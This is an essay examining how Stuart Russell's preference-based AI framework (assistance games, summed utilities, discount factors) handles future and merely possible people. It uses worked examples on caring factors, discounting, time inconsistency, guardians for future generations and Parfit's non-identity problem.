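# Counting future and merely possible people in preference-based AI objectives

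## Russell's proposal and what it says about people not yet born

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is best known as co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. He told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that around 2013 he came to think his field had set up its central problem the wrong way. In that setup, which Russell calls the standard model, an engineer writes down an objective and the machine pursues it. Better machines achieve the objective more reliably. This works for chess, but in the open world nobody can write down everything that people care about, and a capable machine with an incomplete objective will sacrifice whatever the engineer left out.

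In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell (2019) proposes a machine whose purpose is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out not knowing what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. The proposal raises an old question of moral philosophy, because a powerful machine would affect a great many people who do not exist yet, and its actions would help determine who they will be, how many there will be and what they will want. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different people in them. Russell thinks it bears directly on his machines, but he leaves its main question open.

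### The three principles

The first principle reads: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that the machine is initially uncertain about those preferences. The third is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell intends the principles to guide researchers and developers, not to serve as laws for the machine to obey.

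The uncertainty is meant to keep the robot under human control. Suppose a robot is considering an action worth some amount *u* to its owner, and it does not know whether *u* is positive or negative. If it goes ahead, the expected value is the average of *u*. If it waits, and the owner switches it off whenever *u* is negative, then every bad case counts as zero and the average can only stay the same or rise. So an uncertain robot with a competent owner has a reason to leave the off-switch alone, which a robot that is sure of its objective lacks.

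Russell uses "behaviour" broadly to include requests, refusals and silences, and in the podcast he extends it to everything people have ever written, filmed or broadcast.

The term "preference" is broader still. Russell explains it with two films, each showing a future life you might lead in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience. You watch both and say which you prefer, or that you are indifferent. Preferences cover anything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and the machine tries to satisfy each person's own preferences, not one ideal set. In a later essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell says more technically that people have preferences among lotteries over complete futures, where a lottery is a list of possible futures with a probability attached to each. If someone ranks these lotteries consistently, we can assign every future a number, its utility,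 so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The person's choices don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, which can be chosen freely, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

The two wordings differ in how they treat people who may never live. The films show lives that the viewer might lead, so the viewer is alive in both and can't use them to compare living with never existing. A complete future includes everyone who lives in it, even people born long after the person ranking it has died. The unborn could therefore enter the objective in two ways. They could enter as something that living people care about. For example, if a grandmother wants there to be fish in the sea for her great-grandchildren, the machine takes her wish into account like any other. Or they could enter as preference-holders themselves, whose own preferences the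 machine could satisfy or frustrate. The first principle covers the grandmother's wish. Whether it also covers the great-grandchildren's own preferences depends on whose preferences count as "human preferences".

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into mathematics. Researchers now call the result an assistance game: a formal game in which a machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing them and learns about them from what the human does. There are two players, a human **H** and a robot **R**, and the game consists of:

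- a set of world states, $s$;
- a set of actions for each player, with a rule that gives the probability of the next state once both have acted;
- a set of possible reward parameters, $\theta$, of which only the human observes the true one;
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which turns a state, a pair of actions and a parameter into a number;
- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, known to both players;
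- a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they arrive.

The parameter $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Both players know the form of the reward function, so anyone who knew $\theta$ could work out how good any turn of events was for the human. The robot does not know it. At each step the robot sees the state and the human's action, revises its beliefs about $\theta$, and acts. Both players receive the same reward, and both try to maximise its expected discounted sum:

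$$E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

Russell gives an example of how one player passes information to the other. Harriet values a paperclip at *p* dollars and a staple at 1 − *p* dollars. Robbie the robot doesn't know *p* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet makes two items while Robbie watches, and Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Without Robbie, Harriet would make one of each only if she valued the two equally. With Robbie there, if she makes two paperclips, he infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total worth 92*p* dollars to her. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, for a total worth $51. Two paperclips are the better choice only when *p* is above 51/92, or about 55.4 cents, and by symmetry two staples are better only when *p* is below about 44.6 cents. Between those values,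 she makes one of each so that Robbie will infer that he should make 50 of each.

Unborn people have no moves or parameter of their own in this two-player game, so they can enter it only through $\theta$, as something Harriet cares about. The discount factor may reduce their weight further. With $\gamma$ at 0.99 a year, a reward a century away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward today; at 0.95 it counts for 0.6 per cent. Modellers commonly use a discount factor to keep an endless sum finite, and few would defend it as a claim that later people matter less. But in a machine that planned over centuries, it would still give later people less weight, which is hard to reconcile with preferences that are supposed to extend arbitrarily far into the future. A designer could avoid this by using a long but finite horizon and no discounting.

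Real machines would serve more than one Harriet. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, let the robot act for *N* humans whose payoffs may differ widely, and have it maximise the sum of those payoffs. If $u_i(a)$ is the expected utility of person *i* when the robot follows plan *a*, the robot picks the plan with the largest

$$U(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(a)$$

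The July 2020 version of this work deals mostly with honesty. The humans act first, choosing among options that reward each of them differently, and the robot infers from their choices what to do for the group. A person who expects this may choose misleadingly to sway the robot in their favor. The researchers ask how far the reward people lose by doing so discourages them. In the December version, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that misleading choices largely stop being a problem if people must earn a big enough share of the total reward through their own work, because the robot can then learn what they want from that work.

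Russell calls adding up people's utilities a plausible way to give equal weight to everyone's preferences. In support, he cites the economist John Harsanyi's proof that, under fairly weak conditions, an agent acting for a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Adding utilities requires a common unit, which is hard to establish from people's choices. Alice would make the same trades whether she values a lollipop at 1 and a pinprick at −1, or at 1,000 and −1,000, so her choices do not show which scale is hers. Russell suspects that people's scales differ, though not usually by very large factors, and that machines could start with broad guesses and refine them by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience.

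The sum also needs a list of people, which in the formula has *N* names and is complete before the robot acts. The formula gives an answer if the robot's plans only make those *N* people better or worse off, but a plan can also change who belongs on the list.

### Three kinds of choice

Derek Parfit, the philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) did much to shape modern population ethics, classified choices by how they affect who will ever live.

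Many everyday choices don't raise the question of how to count people not yet born. When a household robot decides whether to cook soup or rice for two pensioners, the same two people eat in either case, so the robot compares two sums of their preferences.

A *same-number choice* changes who will exist but not how many people will. Suppose a couple who want exactly one child ask their digital assistant whether to try this year or wait until one of them has finished a degree. They will have one child either way, but it will be a different child if they wait, because a different egg and sperm will meet. The two sums have the same number of terms, but one term belongs to a different person in each.

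A *different-number choice* also changes how many people will exist. For example, a couple with two children may ask whether they can afford a third. The sum for having the child includes an extra term for that child.

The possible children in the last two cases are *contingent people*, who will exist under some of the available options but not all. If the couple decide against a third child, that child is a *merely possible person*, someone who would have existed if they had chosen otherwise.

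The sum is straightforward for the pensioners' dinner. The arithmetic also works for the couple who may wait a year, but its meaning is less clear. Even if the later child would have the better life, a child born earlier could hardly complain that the couple did not wait, because waiting would have produced someone else. This is the root of what philosophers call the non-identity problem. For the third child, even the arithmetic is incomplete. When the list of people is the same under every option, the zero point on each person's scale does not matter, since moving it adds the same constant to that person's term under every option and the constants cancel. The third child exists under only one option, so that child's constant does not cancel. Whether the child adds to the total or subtracts from it therefore depends on where the zero lies, which choices alone do not determine.

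A plan for a country's energy supply or housing changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a generation or two, it will have changed both which people exist and how many. Most large decisions have this kind of effect, and Russell has in mind machines whose actions would affect the world on that scale.

### What Russell says about future people

Russell first mentions unborn people on page 174 (in the publisher's proof of August 2019), directly after the first principle. He has just asked how a machine should trade off the preferences of different humans, and for the time being he proposes to treat everyone equally. He remarks that this resembles early utilitarianism and needs many caveats. Perhaps the most important, he writes, concerns the "possibly vast number of people not yet born" and how to take their preferences into account. He assumes that the machine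 should take those preferences into account but gives no method for doing so.

Russell's next paragraph, on whether animals' preferences should count too, makes that assumption look less secure. Humans care about animals, he says, so a machine that serves humans will give animals the weight that humans give them. Counting the animals' own preferences as well would mean building machines that care more about animals than humans do, which he calls "a difficult position to sustain". A similar argument could be made against counting the preferences of people not yet born. If living people give little thought to those who will live in the year 2300, then a machine that counted those future people's own preferences would care more about them than the living do. Russell does not draw this conclusion, and he could perhaps avoid it, because he insists that his machines are to be beneficial to humans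 in particular, and the people of 2300 will be human. That would explain why the machine counts their preferences but not those of animals. It would also mean that concern among the living is not the only basis for counting a preference, and Russell never says what the other basis is.

Russell returns to the subject in the chapter on complications. He thinks the two debates about utilitarianism that matter most to anyone designing machines for many people are how to compare utilities between persons and how to compare them across populations of different sizes. On page 224 he introduces the second as one that arises when decisions affect *who* will exist, but every example that follows is about *how many* people will exist. Here he does not discuss same-number choices, which affect who will exist but not how many, although these also cause difficulty.

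Russell's first example is Thanos, the villain of the film *Avengers: Infinity War*, who believes that if half of all people disappeared, the rest would be more than twice as happy. Russell dismisses this as the kind of naïve calculation that gives utilitarianism a bad name. If *N* people have a utility of *u* each, the total is *Nu*; if half as many have more than 2*u* each, the total is larger. The arithmetic is correct, but the premise that the survivors would be that much happier is absurd. The example is also slightly odd for a discussion of people not yet born, because Thanos kills people who already exist, and their preferences count whatever he does. A policy that leads to fewer births takes nobody's life away, so any objections to it must be of another sort.

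Russell then turns to the second question, which he credits to Henry Sidgwick, who argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the right population is the one with the greatest total happiness. On this view, a population should stop growing when further growth would lower the total. If an island could support 100 people with a utility of 10 each, 150 with 8 each, or 250 with 4 each, the totals would be 1,000, 1,200 and 1,000. Sidgwick would choose 150 people, although each would be worse off than in a population of 100. Russell then gives Parfit's argument that repeated steps of this kind, each doubling the population and making everyone very slightly less happy, lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Russell notes that Parfit spent more than thirty years looking for a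 way to avoid this conclusion and did not find one.

In one sentence on page 225, Russell says he suspects that we are "missing some fundamental axioms", like those that govern an individual's rational preferences. For a single person, a few modest conditions, such as that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, are enough to guarantee a utility function. Russell hopes for a similarly short list for populations, which a machine could use to rank futures with different numbers of people in them. However, his endnote to the sentence cites a paper by Peter Eckersley on impossibility theorems, and results of that type suggest that the problem may be too many attractive axioms, which cannot all hold together.

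Russell thinks the matter is urgent because machines with enough foresight will consider plans that lead to larger or smaller populations, as the Chinese government did with its one-child policy in 1979. People will probably ask AI systems for help with climate change, and some of the solutions may limit or reduce the population. But if larger populations are better, and if the vast numbers of people who might live centuries from now deserve significant weight, then humanity should be working much harder on ways to leave the Earth. He fears that a mistake could lead to either an enormous population with barely tolerable lives or a tiny one of perfectly happy people. He briefly considers assigning probabilities to rival moral theories, but doubts the idea. He concludes on page 226 that people must work out which theory avoids unacceptable consequences before they make such decisions or hand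 them over to machines. In the next paragraph he moves on, asking the reader to be optimistic and suppose that Harriet has solved the problem.

Russell's condition that this question be settled first is sensible but will be hard to meet. A system that helps plan a country's energy supply will influence how many people live there even if philosophers haven't settled the question, so its designers have to adopt some answer, if only implicitly. For example, an objective that adds up the utilities of people alive on the day the system starts gives everyone born later no weight of their own.

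The condition also fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal. Russell denies that he wants to install a value system in machines, which he calls exactly the mistake to avoid, and he says AI researchers have no business deciding what human preferences should be. But a machine cannot learn a rule for comparing a world of eight billion people with a world of four billion from one person's preferences about their own life. It could learn people's opinions on population, but someone would still have to give it a rule for combining them and for deciding whether the people whom the choice would bring into existence get a say. Russell allows one such intervention elsewhere in the book, when he says designers may reasonably introduce a cautious bias against people who enjoy the suffering of others. A population rule would be a second, much larger intervention.

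On page 178, Russell plays down the importance of moral dilemmas for AI. He argues that machines could resolve most of them wrongly without catastrophe for humanity, and that the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. In note 13 to that chapter, he acknowledges that anti-natalists disagree. They hold that it is wrong to have children, because to live is to suffer and because humans do so much damage to the Earth. Russell writes that if you regard the existence of humanity as a dilemma, then he supposes he does want machines to resolve it "the right way". He does not say which way that is, though the context leaves little doubt that he means survival.

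Extinction is the most extreme different-number choice, and Russell's framework offers some protection against it. Almost everyone alive would hate to see humanity end, so a machine that serves their preferences would try to prevent it. But this protection depends entirely on what living people want. If a future generation came to prefer growing old in comfort without having children, the same machine would help them do so, unless people who might otherwise have lived also count in their own right. Russell recalls a similar problem from an older debate, in which R. N. Smart responded to Karl Popper's 1945 proposal that we should minimise suffering by saying that the surest method would be to eliminate the human race.

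Outside *Human Compatible*, Russell's remarks on the unborn are few and short. In a *New York Times* article in October 2019, he wrote that machines must be uncertain about our objectives because those objectives are in all eight billion people now alive and also "in generations yet unborn". Read literally, this treats future people as having preferences of their own, not merely as objects of concern. It goes further than the book, where the machine learns one preference model for each person on Earth. But one phrase in a newspaper is weak evidence of a considered position, and Russell doesn't suggest in the article how a machine would find out what those generations want.

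The topic next appears in *The Future of AI*, slides for a 2021 Berkeley course, where Russell lists seven areas of ongoing research on assistance for many humans, including "Potential humans (population ethics), future humans". The wording suggests that he distinguishes people who will exist from people who merely might, which is the distinction that matters for contingent people, but the slides do not develop it. The only result they give for one robot serving many humans is an extension of Harsanyi's theorem to people who disagree about what will happen, and it too is about a given group of people.

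Three later pieces don't mention people not yet born, so they give no sign that Russell changed his view. In a July 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell names three open problems about the humans in the game: their preferences change, they do not act fully rationally, and there are many of them. His undated essay with the same title as the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, repeats the three principles word for word and calls social aggregation the open problem closest to moral philosophy. Under that heading it lists the preferences of evil people, the desire to outdo others, and the comparison of utilities between persons. *If We Succeed* has the same list. It also raises the hard question of whether a machine should try to help the 2022 or the 2035 version of a person whose preferences may have changed in between, but that person is already alive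 when the machine starts work.

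## Why the framework hears only people alive now

Under the third principle, a machine learns what people prefer from what they do, and people who are not yet born have not done anything it could learn from. All the evidence Russell describes comes from people who are alive or once were.

### The missing evidence

Russell gives the third principle two purposes. The first is to make machines more useful to people as they learn more about what people want. The second is to tie the word "preference" to something observable. He argues that if a preference had no effect on any choice a person makes or might make, it would probably be meaningless to say the person has it.

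Future people's preferences pass this test, because it covers hypothetical choices as well as actual ones. A girl born in 2090 will choose fresh water over brackish water if anyone offers her both, so her preference is meaningful, but she has left no trace of it. Russell's evidence includes Sumerian records of copper traded for barley and even the way people arrange their houses. Carpets suggest that people like soft, warm floors, and vases in the middle of tables suggest that people don't want the vases to fall. All of this evidence is about the past. A machine can use it to learn a fair amount about a Sumerian merchant it can no longer help, but it can learn nothing directly about the girl, even though it could still help her.

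Developers who train today's language models face the same limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons and then adjust the model to produce responses that score well. Since the annotators are few and see only a small sample of cases, the scoring function has to generalise to new responses, new prompts and the wider population of users. Developers who doubt any of these extrapolations can collect more comparisons, but not from users who will be born in 2090.

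Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that a user's ratings of a conversation are a poor guide to what will be good for that user over time. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who at first became more productive with AI but gradually lost expertise. Someone who follows those doctors for long enough can discover the harm. For people not yet born, such checking can start only after their birth, when a dam may already have flooded the valley where they would have lived.

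### Predicting what later people will want

The obvious way to include future people is to predict their preferences from our own. Russell already expects machines to start with broad beliefs about people they have never met, and in principle those beliefs could also cover people not yet born. He points out that human biology has stayed fairly constant, so people generally avoid pain, hunger and thirst, while most of their other preferences come from culture and family. A machine could therefore be confident that the people of 2200 will want clean water, safety and children who survive infancy. Such predictions would be very useful, because most of the serious harm a machine could do to future people, such as poisoning an aquifer, would be harm on any plausible guess about their preferences.

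Guesses about future people's preferences get worse the more those preferences depend on culture. Russell mentions second-century Rome, with its slaves and gladiators, as a society whose preferences no sensible person would want to copy today. A machine built there to predict our preferences would have been right that we want a water supply, but wrong that we want gladiator fights. Russell adds that later generations may find our treatment of animals repulsive.

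*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) describes two general weaknesses of inference from behaviour that make long-range prediction harder still. Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, and choices are reliable evidence only about situations that people actually meet. Two models of human preferences could both fit everything people do today but make different predictions about life with different technology and institutions. Today's behaviour could not show which model was right about the people of 2200.

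Russell's machine can handle a good deal of uncertainty about preferences. Suppose it could flood a valley to make a reservoir, and it assigns equal probabilities to later residents valuing the reservoir at +10 or −10, compared with the valley as it is. If the machine builds now, the expected value for those residents is zero. If it leaves the valley alone and they can build the reservoir themselves if they want it, the expected value is 5, less whatever they lose by waiting. As in the off-switch example, this reasoning favours plans that leave people able to choose later.

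But the machine has this reason to wait only if its objective includes the later residents' gains and losses. In the two-player assistance game it does not, and even accurate predictions of what those residents would want cannot add them. Such predictions don't determine whether the machine should serve those people, or how much weight each should get against everybody else.

People not yet born cannot correct a robot that wrongly predicts what they will want. Suppose an action is worth +1 to Harriet and −5 to people born in the next century, and Harriet thinks only of herself. She will not switch the robot off, and the robot will take her inaction as evidence that the action is good, even though the people born later would have stopped it if they could. What they eventually want will also depend partly on what machines have done in the meantime, because machines change preferences as well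 as satisfying them.

### Counting through the living

Future people also count indirectly in the objective, because some people alive now care about them. A grandmother may want there to be fish in the sea for her great-grandchildren, for example. Russell's model of altruism can be used to calculate how much weight such preferences give future people.

He divides a person's preferences into those about their own intrinsic well-being (shelter, warmth, safety and so on) and those about the well-being of others. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are Alice's and Bob's intrinsic well-being, their utilities are

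$$U_A = w_A + C_{AB}\,w_B, \qquad U_B = w_B + C_{BA}\,w_A$$

where the caring factor $C_{AB}$ measures how much Alice cares about Bob. A robot that maximises the sum of the two utilities therefore maximises

$$(1 + C_{BA})\,w_A + (1 + C_{AB})\,w_B$$

Alice's well-being counts once because she is in the sum, and a little more because Bob cares about her.

Now add Carol, who is not yet born but will exist whatever the robot does. Alice and Bob both care about her, so each of their utilities gains a term in $w_C$. Carol has no utility of her own in the sum, because the robot adds up only the utilities of living people. The terms containing her well-being come to

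$$(C_{AC} + C_{BC})\,w_C$$

The same holds for any number of people. An unborn person's weight is the sum of living people's caring factors for that person, while a living person's weight is one plus the sum of other living people's caring factors for them.

With 1,000 living people, the weights come out as follows.

| Caring factor for each other living person | Caring factor for each unborn person | Weight of a living person | Weight of an unborn person | Unborn weight as a share of living weight |
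|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.999 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.0999 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1.999 | 0.1 | 5% |

In the top two rows, people care about the unborn exactly as much as they care about one another. The unborn still count for less because they lack the 1 that each living person gets.

In a much larger population, the 1 that unborn people lack could become trivial. If eight billion people all had a caring factor of 0.001 for everyone, living or unborn, an unborn person would have a weight of 8,000,000 and a living person about 8,000,001. But nobody cares about strangers that much. It would mean giving them, taken together, eight million times the weight of one's own life.

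It is more realistic to suppose that people have limited concern to share. Let each living person's caring factors add up to $T$ for all other living people and $S$ for all future people. Then making every future person better off by one unit counts $S/(1+T)$ times as much as doing the same for every living person, however many future people there are. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $10^{14}$ people may yet live if humanity stays on Earth, or about 10,000 for each person now alive. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating such figures very cautiously. If the estimate were right, and each living person cared about the whole future as much as about their own life, the average future person would have a weight of 0.00008.

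The average also doesn't show how steeply concern declines over time. In a footnote, Gabriel accepts that a machine aligned with people's preferences or interests can be concerned for future people if the present generation cares about them or has a stake in how they fare. He expects these reasons to weaken for more distant people. If concern halved with each generation, it would fall to about a thousandth after ten. Gabriel concludes that concern for future people should rest instead on the idea that they have value themselves and deserve consideration in the design of powerful technologies. He offers no measurements, and many people hold moral views about posterity that may cover more distant generations than their affections do. Still, probably few living people care as much about someone born in 2600 as about a grandchild.

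Two further problems concern what living people care about. Harriet may want her descendants to be devout, and they may not want to be. Russell's formula avoids this by making her care about their intrinsic well-being, but then the robot needs to know what their well-being consists in, and it lacks the evidence. Caring factors can also be negative. If 1,000 people each had a factor of −0.0001 for the future children of a rival group, each child would have a weight of −0.1, and the robot would have a reason to make their lives worse. A living member of the group, disliked just as much, would still have a weight of about 0.9. Russell is willing to have designers discount malice, but that would only raise the children's weight to zero.

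A designer might therefore add future people's utilities to the sum directly, giving them the weight of 1 they lack. The objection is that this counts them twice, once for their own sake and again through everyone who cares about them. Equal weight could also let future people outweigh the living, since Greaves and MacAskill estimate that they outnumber us by ten thousand to one. Russell makes a similar point about animals in a note, saying that equal weight for every animal would be catastrophic because Antarctic krill alone outnumber humans fifty thousand to one.

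The double-counting objection is weaker than it seems, because Russell's sum already double-counts living people. Bob's well-being enters through Bob and again through Alice. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar complaint against utilitarianism, arguing that preferences about how other people fare give more than a fair share to the people others favour. If that is a good reason to leave out caring factors, a designer should leave them out for everyone and count each person once, including future people. Otherwise, future people can have both a weight of 1 for their own well-being and the caring factors, as living people do. Neither case supports giving the extra 1 only to people who are alive when the machine is switched on.

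### Discounting later benefits

The discount factor in the assistance game further reduces future people's weight. At 0.97 a year, a benefit 100 years from now counts about 0.05 times as much as the same benefit today. If an unborn person's weight was already 0.1, discounting over those 100 years would reduce it to about 0.005. A benefit to one person today would count about as much as an equal benefit to each of 17 trillion people a thousand years from now.

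Russell's account of preferences doesn't require a discount factor. He says that researchers originally used sums of rewards because they were mathematically convenient, and that Harriet may reasonably prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five worth 10 each. If she ranks whole futures, her ranking already reflects any impatience she has, so any further discount factor comes from the designer.

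People have long disputed whether the designer has a good reason to include a discount rate. Economists commonly discount future income, partly because later people may be richer and so benefit less from an extra pound. Pure time discounting is more radical, as it gives well-being itself less weight simply because it comes later. Schmidt and Barrett report that most philosophers reject it, although a few, including Joseph Heath, defend it. Opponents argue that a toothache in 2126 will hurt as much as one today, and that when a pain occurs seems no better a reason to ignore it than where it occurs. The Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928.

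The economist Kenneth Arrow defended some discounting on the ground that, without it, morality would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. If one generation's savings could benefit a hundred later generations, maximizing the undiscounted sum would require that generation to live in near poverty. This is a serious worry for a machine that would act on the result. But a designer could deal with it directly, by limiting how much the machine may take from the living. Discounting, by contrast, also gives less weight to benefits for later people that would require almost no sacrifice from the living.

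A more modest defence appeals to partiality. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour its immediate successors over remote ones. Schmidt and Barrett cite Andreas Mogensen for such an argument, but consider the discount rate it would justify too small to undermine concern for the distant future. The argument looks even weaker for a preference-based machine, because people's caring factors already include their partiality, and a discount for the same partiality would count it twice.

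Uncertainty about the right discount rate also supports some discounting, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued, but at a rate that falls over time. Suppose the right annual discount factor is equally likely to be 1, which means no discounting, or 0.97. A benefit in 100 years then has an average weight of about 0.52, and one in 1,000 years still has about 0.5, because nearly all of the remaining weight comes from the possibility that the factor is 1.

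The risk of extinction is different because it concerns whether later people will exist at all. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that the annual risk is high enough for us to think mainly about the next few thousand years. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium. A machine should include this risk in its forecasts rather than in a fixed discount factor, because its own actions may change the risk and a fixed factor would hide the benefit of reducing it.

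In *An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development* (1996), the economist Graciela Chichilnisky called a way of ranking endless streams of utility a "dictatorship of the present" if, whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is some date after which no change in utility could reverse the ranking. Discounting has this property. With a discount factor of 0.97 and yearly utility between 0 and 1, everything after the first 116 years can add at most about 0.97 to the discounted total. A plan that is a full unit ahead by then ranks higher, even if utility in every later year is 0 under that plan and 1 under the other. Chichilnisky also ruled out a dictatorship of the future, in which no finite number of generations can affect the ranking, and she proposed criteria that combine a discounted sum with a separate term for the very long run.

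In a footnote to *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) worries that preference-learning methods such as the assistance game may commit us to person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, because they pool the preferences of existing agents. He adds, briefly and tentatively, that this could lead machines to follow undesirable principles such as dictatorship of the present. The danger he describes can arise even without discounting. If a machine adds up only the utilities of people alive now, and those people care about nobody born later, then nothing that happens after the last of them dies can affect its choice.

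If people alive now care about future people, the framework may no longer be a dictatorship of the present in Chichilnisky's sense, because enough misery in the distant future could outweigh a small gain today. Those future people would still depend entirely on the goodwill of people alive now.

### When the list of people changes

So far, the list has contained the people alive on the day the machine starts work. Russell seems to want a list that can change. He says the three principles require machines to learn and carry out the "current preferences of current humans", rather than those of designers who may be long dead. In a note, he imagines the people of 2019 trying to build machines that will honour their preferences in 2099. He compares this to a constitution that allows no amendments, and thinks the people of 2099 should be able to overrule it after suitable deliberation, since they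 and their descendants must live with the consequences.

Updating the sum as people are born and die is better for future people, who count fully once they are born. But it also changes the machine's objective with every birth and death, so a plan that is best for the people alive today may no longer be best for those alive when it is time to finish it.

Suppose a village of 1,000 people has a machine that could plant a forest in 2030, making each of them worse off by 1. By 2070, 400 of them will still be alive, along with 600 people born since, who will exist whatever the machine does. Felling the forest in 2070 would be worth 10 to each of the 400 and nothing to the others. Leaving it would be worth 8 to each of the 600 and nothing to the older villagers. If nobody cares about anyone else, the best plan in 2030 is to plant and then fell the forest, which brings the people then alive a net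 gain of 3,000. In 2070, however, felling is worth 4,000 and leaving the trees is worth 4,800, so the machine leaves them.

A far-sighted machine would expect this in 2030. If the village will never fell the trees, planting them costs the people of 2030 a total of 1,000 and brings them nothing, so the machine may not plant. Or it may sign a contract that forces the village to fell the forest. If the contract costs 500, the people of 2030 still gain 2,500. In both cases, the 600 younger villagers end up without a forest they would have valued at 4,800. Russell retells the story of Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, who bound only himself, the machine would bind people who had no say in the contract.

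Strong enough concern for the unborn would help. In 2030, the machine would plan to leave the forest standing if each of the 600 had a weight above about 0.83, far more than the 0.1 in the earlier example. A machine that kept to the original list would avoid the inconsistency, but by 2110 almost everyone it served would be dead. A machine that counted all 1,600 people equally from the start would plant the forest and leave it alone, with no reason to change that plan in 2070. But it would have to predict what the 600 will want, and it would need a list of future people that does not depend on its own decisions. The example assumes such a list, which real machines would rarely have.

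### Guardians and simulated spokespeople

Schmidt and Barrett point out that future people, unlike most other groups, cannot defend their interests in politics or markets. One remedy is to appoint someone to represent them. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008. A Welsh law of 2015 set up a commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them. Tyler John and William MacAskill have proposed citizens' assemblies with a duty to consider the interests of future generations.

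Some experimental evidence suggests that a spokesperson changes what people decide. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues had groups in a laboratory choose between an option that paid them more and one that left more for the groups after them. When one member was assigned to speak for future generations, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent otherwise. In Russell's terms, the spokesperson seems to have raised the others' caring factors, at least during the experiment. The participants were all living people imagining what later ones would say, so the result doesn't show that they imagined correctly.

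A designer could add a guardian to the assistance game as an extra player. The machine would treat the guardian's choices as evidence of what future people want and could let the guardian veto a plan. This would partly make up for the missing off-switch, because someone would have the job of objecting to an action worth +1 to Harriet and −5 to people born later. The gap in the evidence would remain, because the guardian's choices reveal what the guardian believes about future people, and those beliefs come from the same record of past and present behaviour that the machine has.

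A language model that plays a resident of 2126 would have the same limitation. It could draw on a vast amount of writing and might think of interests that a human guardian would overlook, but its answers would still be predictions. Fluent, first-person wording could make them seem like testimony. Researchers could test the method by training a model only on texts written before 1926, asking it to speak for the people of 2026, and comparing its answers with what people now want. If the answers matched well, that would justify some trust in forecasts over a century, provided that people change no more in the next hundred years than they did in the last hundred.

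Someone would also have to decide how much weight a guardian's vote should have. One vote among a thousand would give all future people the same combined weight as one living person, while allocating votes in proportion to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate would leave the living with almost no influence. A guardian who opposes a plan on behalf of the people of 2126 may also be speaking for people who will be born only if the plan goes ahead.

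## Choices that change who will exist: the non-identity problem

Suppose a guardian for the people of 2126 opposes a plan to use up a country's cheap fuel because it will leave them poorer. If the plan goes ahead anyway, the people of 2126 may well reject the guardian's objection, since their lives are decent and they would never have been born if the country had listened. Other people would have lived instead, with better lives and good reason to thank the guardian. A language model speaking for the residents of 2126 would have the same difficulty, because either choice produces residents who have reason to be glad of it.

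Robert Adams, Thomas Schwartz and Derek Parfit independently discovered the non-identity problem. Parfit (1982) argued in *Future generations* that policies such as using up resources do not harm the people born as a result, provided that their lives are worth living. The best-known version is in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984).

### How the argument works

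The first step in the argument is that who is born depends on when conception happens, as with the couple who might wait a year. Parfit claims that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed. Even a few seconds' delay would almost certainly have meant a different sperm, but he allows a month to avoid arguing about whether the same egg with another sperm would still have been you. He claims only that you would in fact never have existed, not that your existence would have been impossible, so people with quite different theories of personal identity can agree with him.

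The second step extends the argument from couples to populations. A choice between two large policies changes when many couples conceive, so different children are born, and they have different descendants. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, nobody living in the community would have been born if the other policy had been chosen. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

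A simple model gives a sense of the speed. Suppose that whenever both parents exist under either policy, there is a 90 per cent chance that they have the same child under both. A child needs two parents, so if $s_n$ is the share of generation $n$ that exists under both policies, and people pair off at random,

$$s_{n+1} = 0.9\, s_n^2$$

If the first generation's parents are all already alive, the share of people who would exist with or without the policy falls from 90 per cent in that generation to 73, 48, 21 and 4 per cent in the next four, and to about 0.1 per cent in the sixth. In reality, the decline would be slower because people from places the policy barely affected would tend to marry one another. But 90 per cent is a generous estimate for a policy that alters a whole economy.

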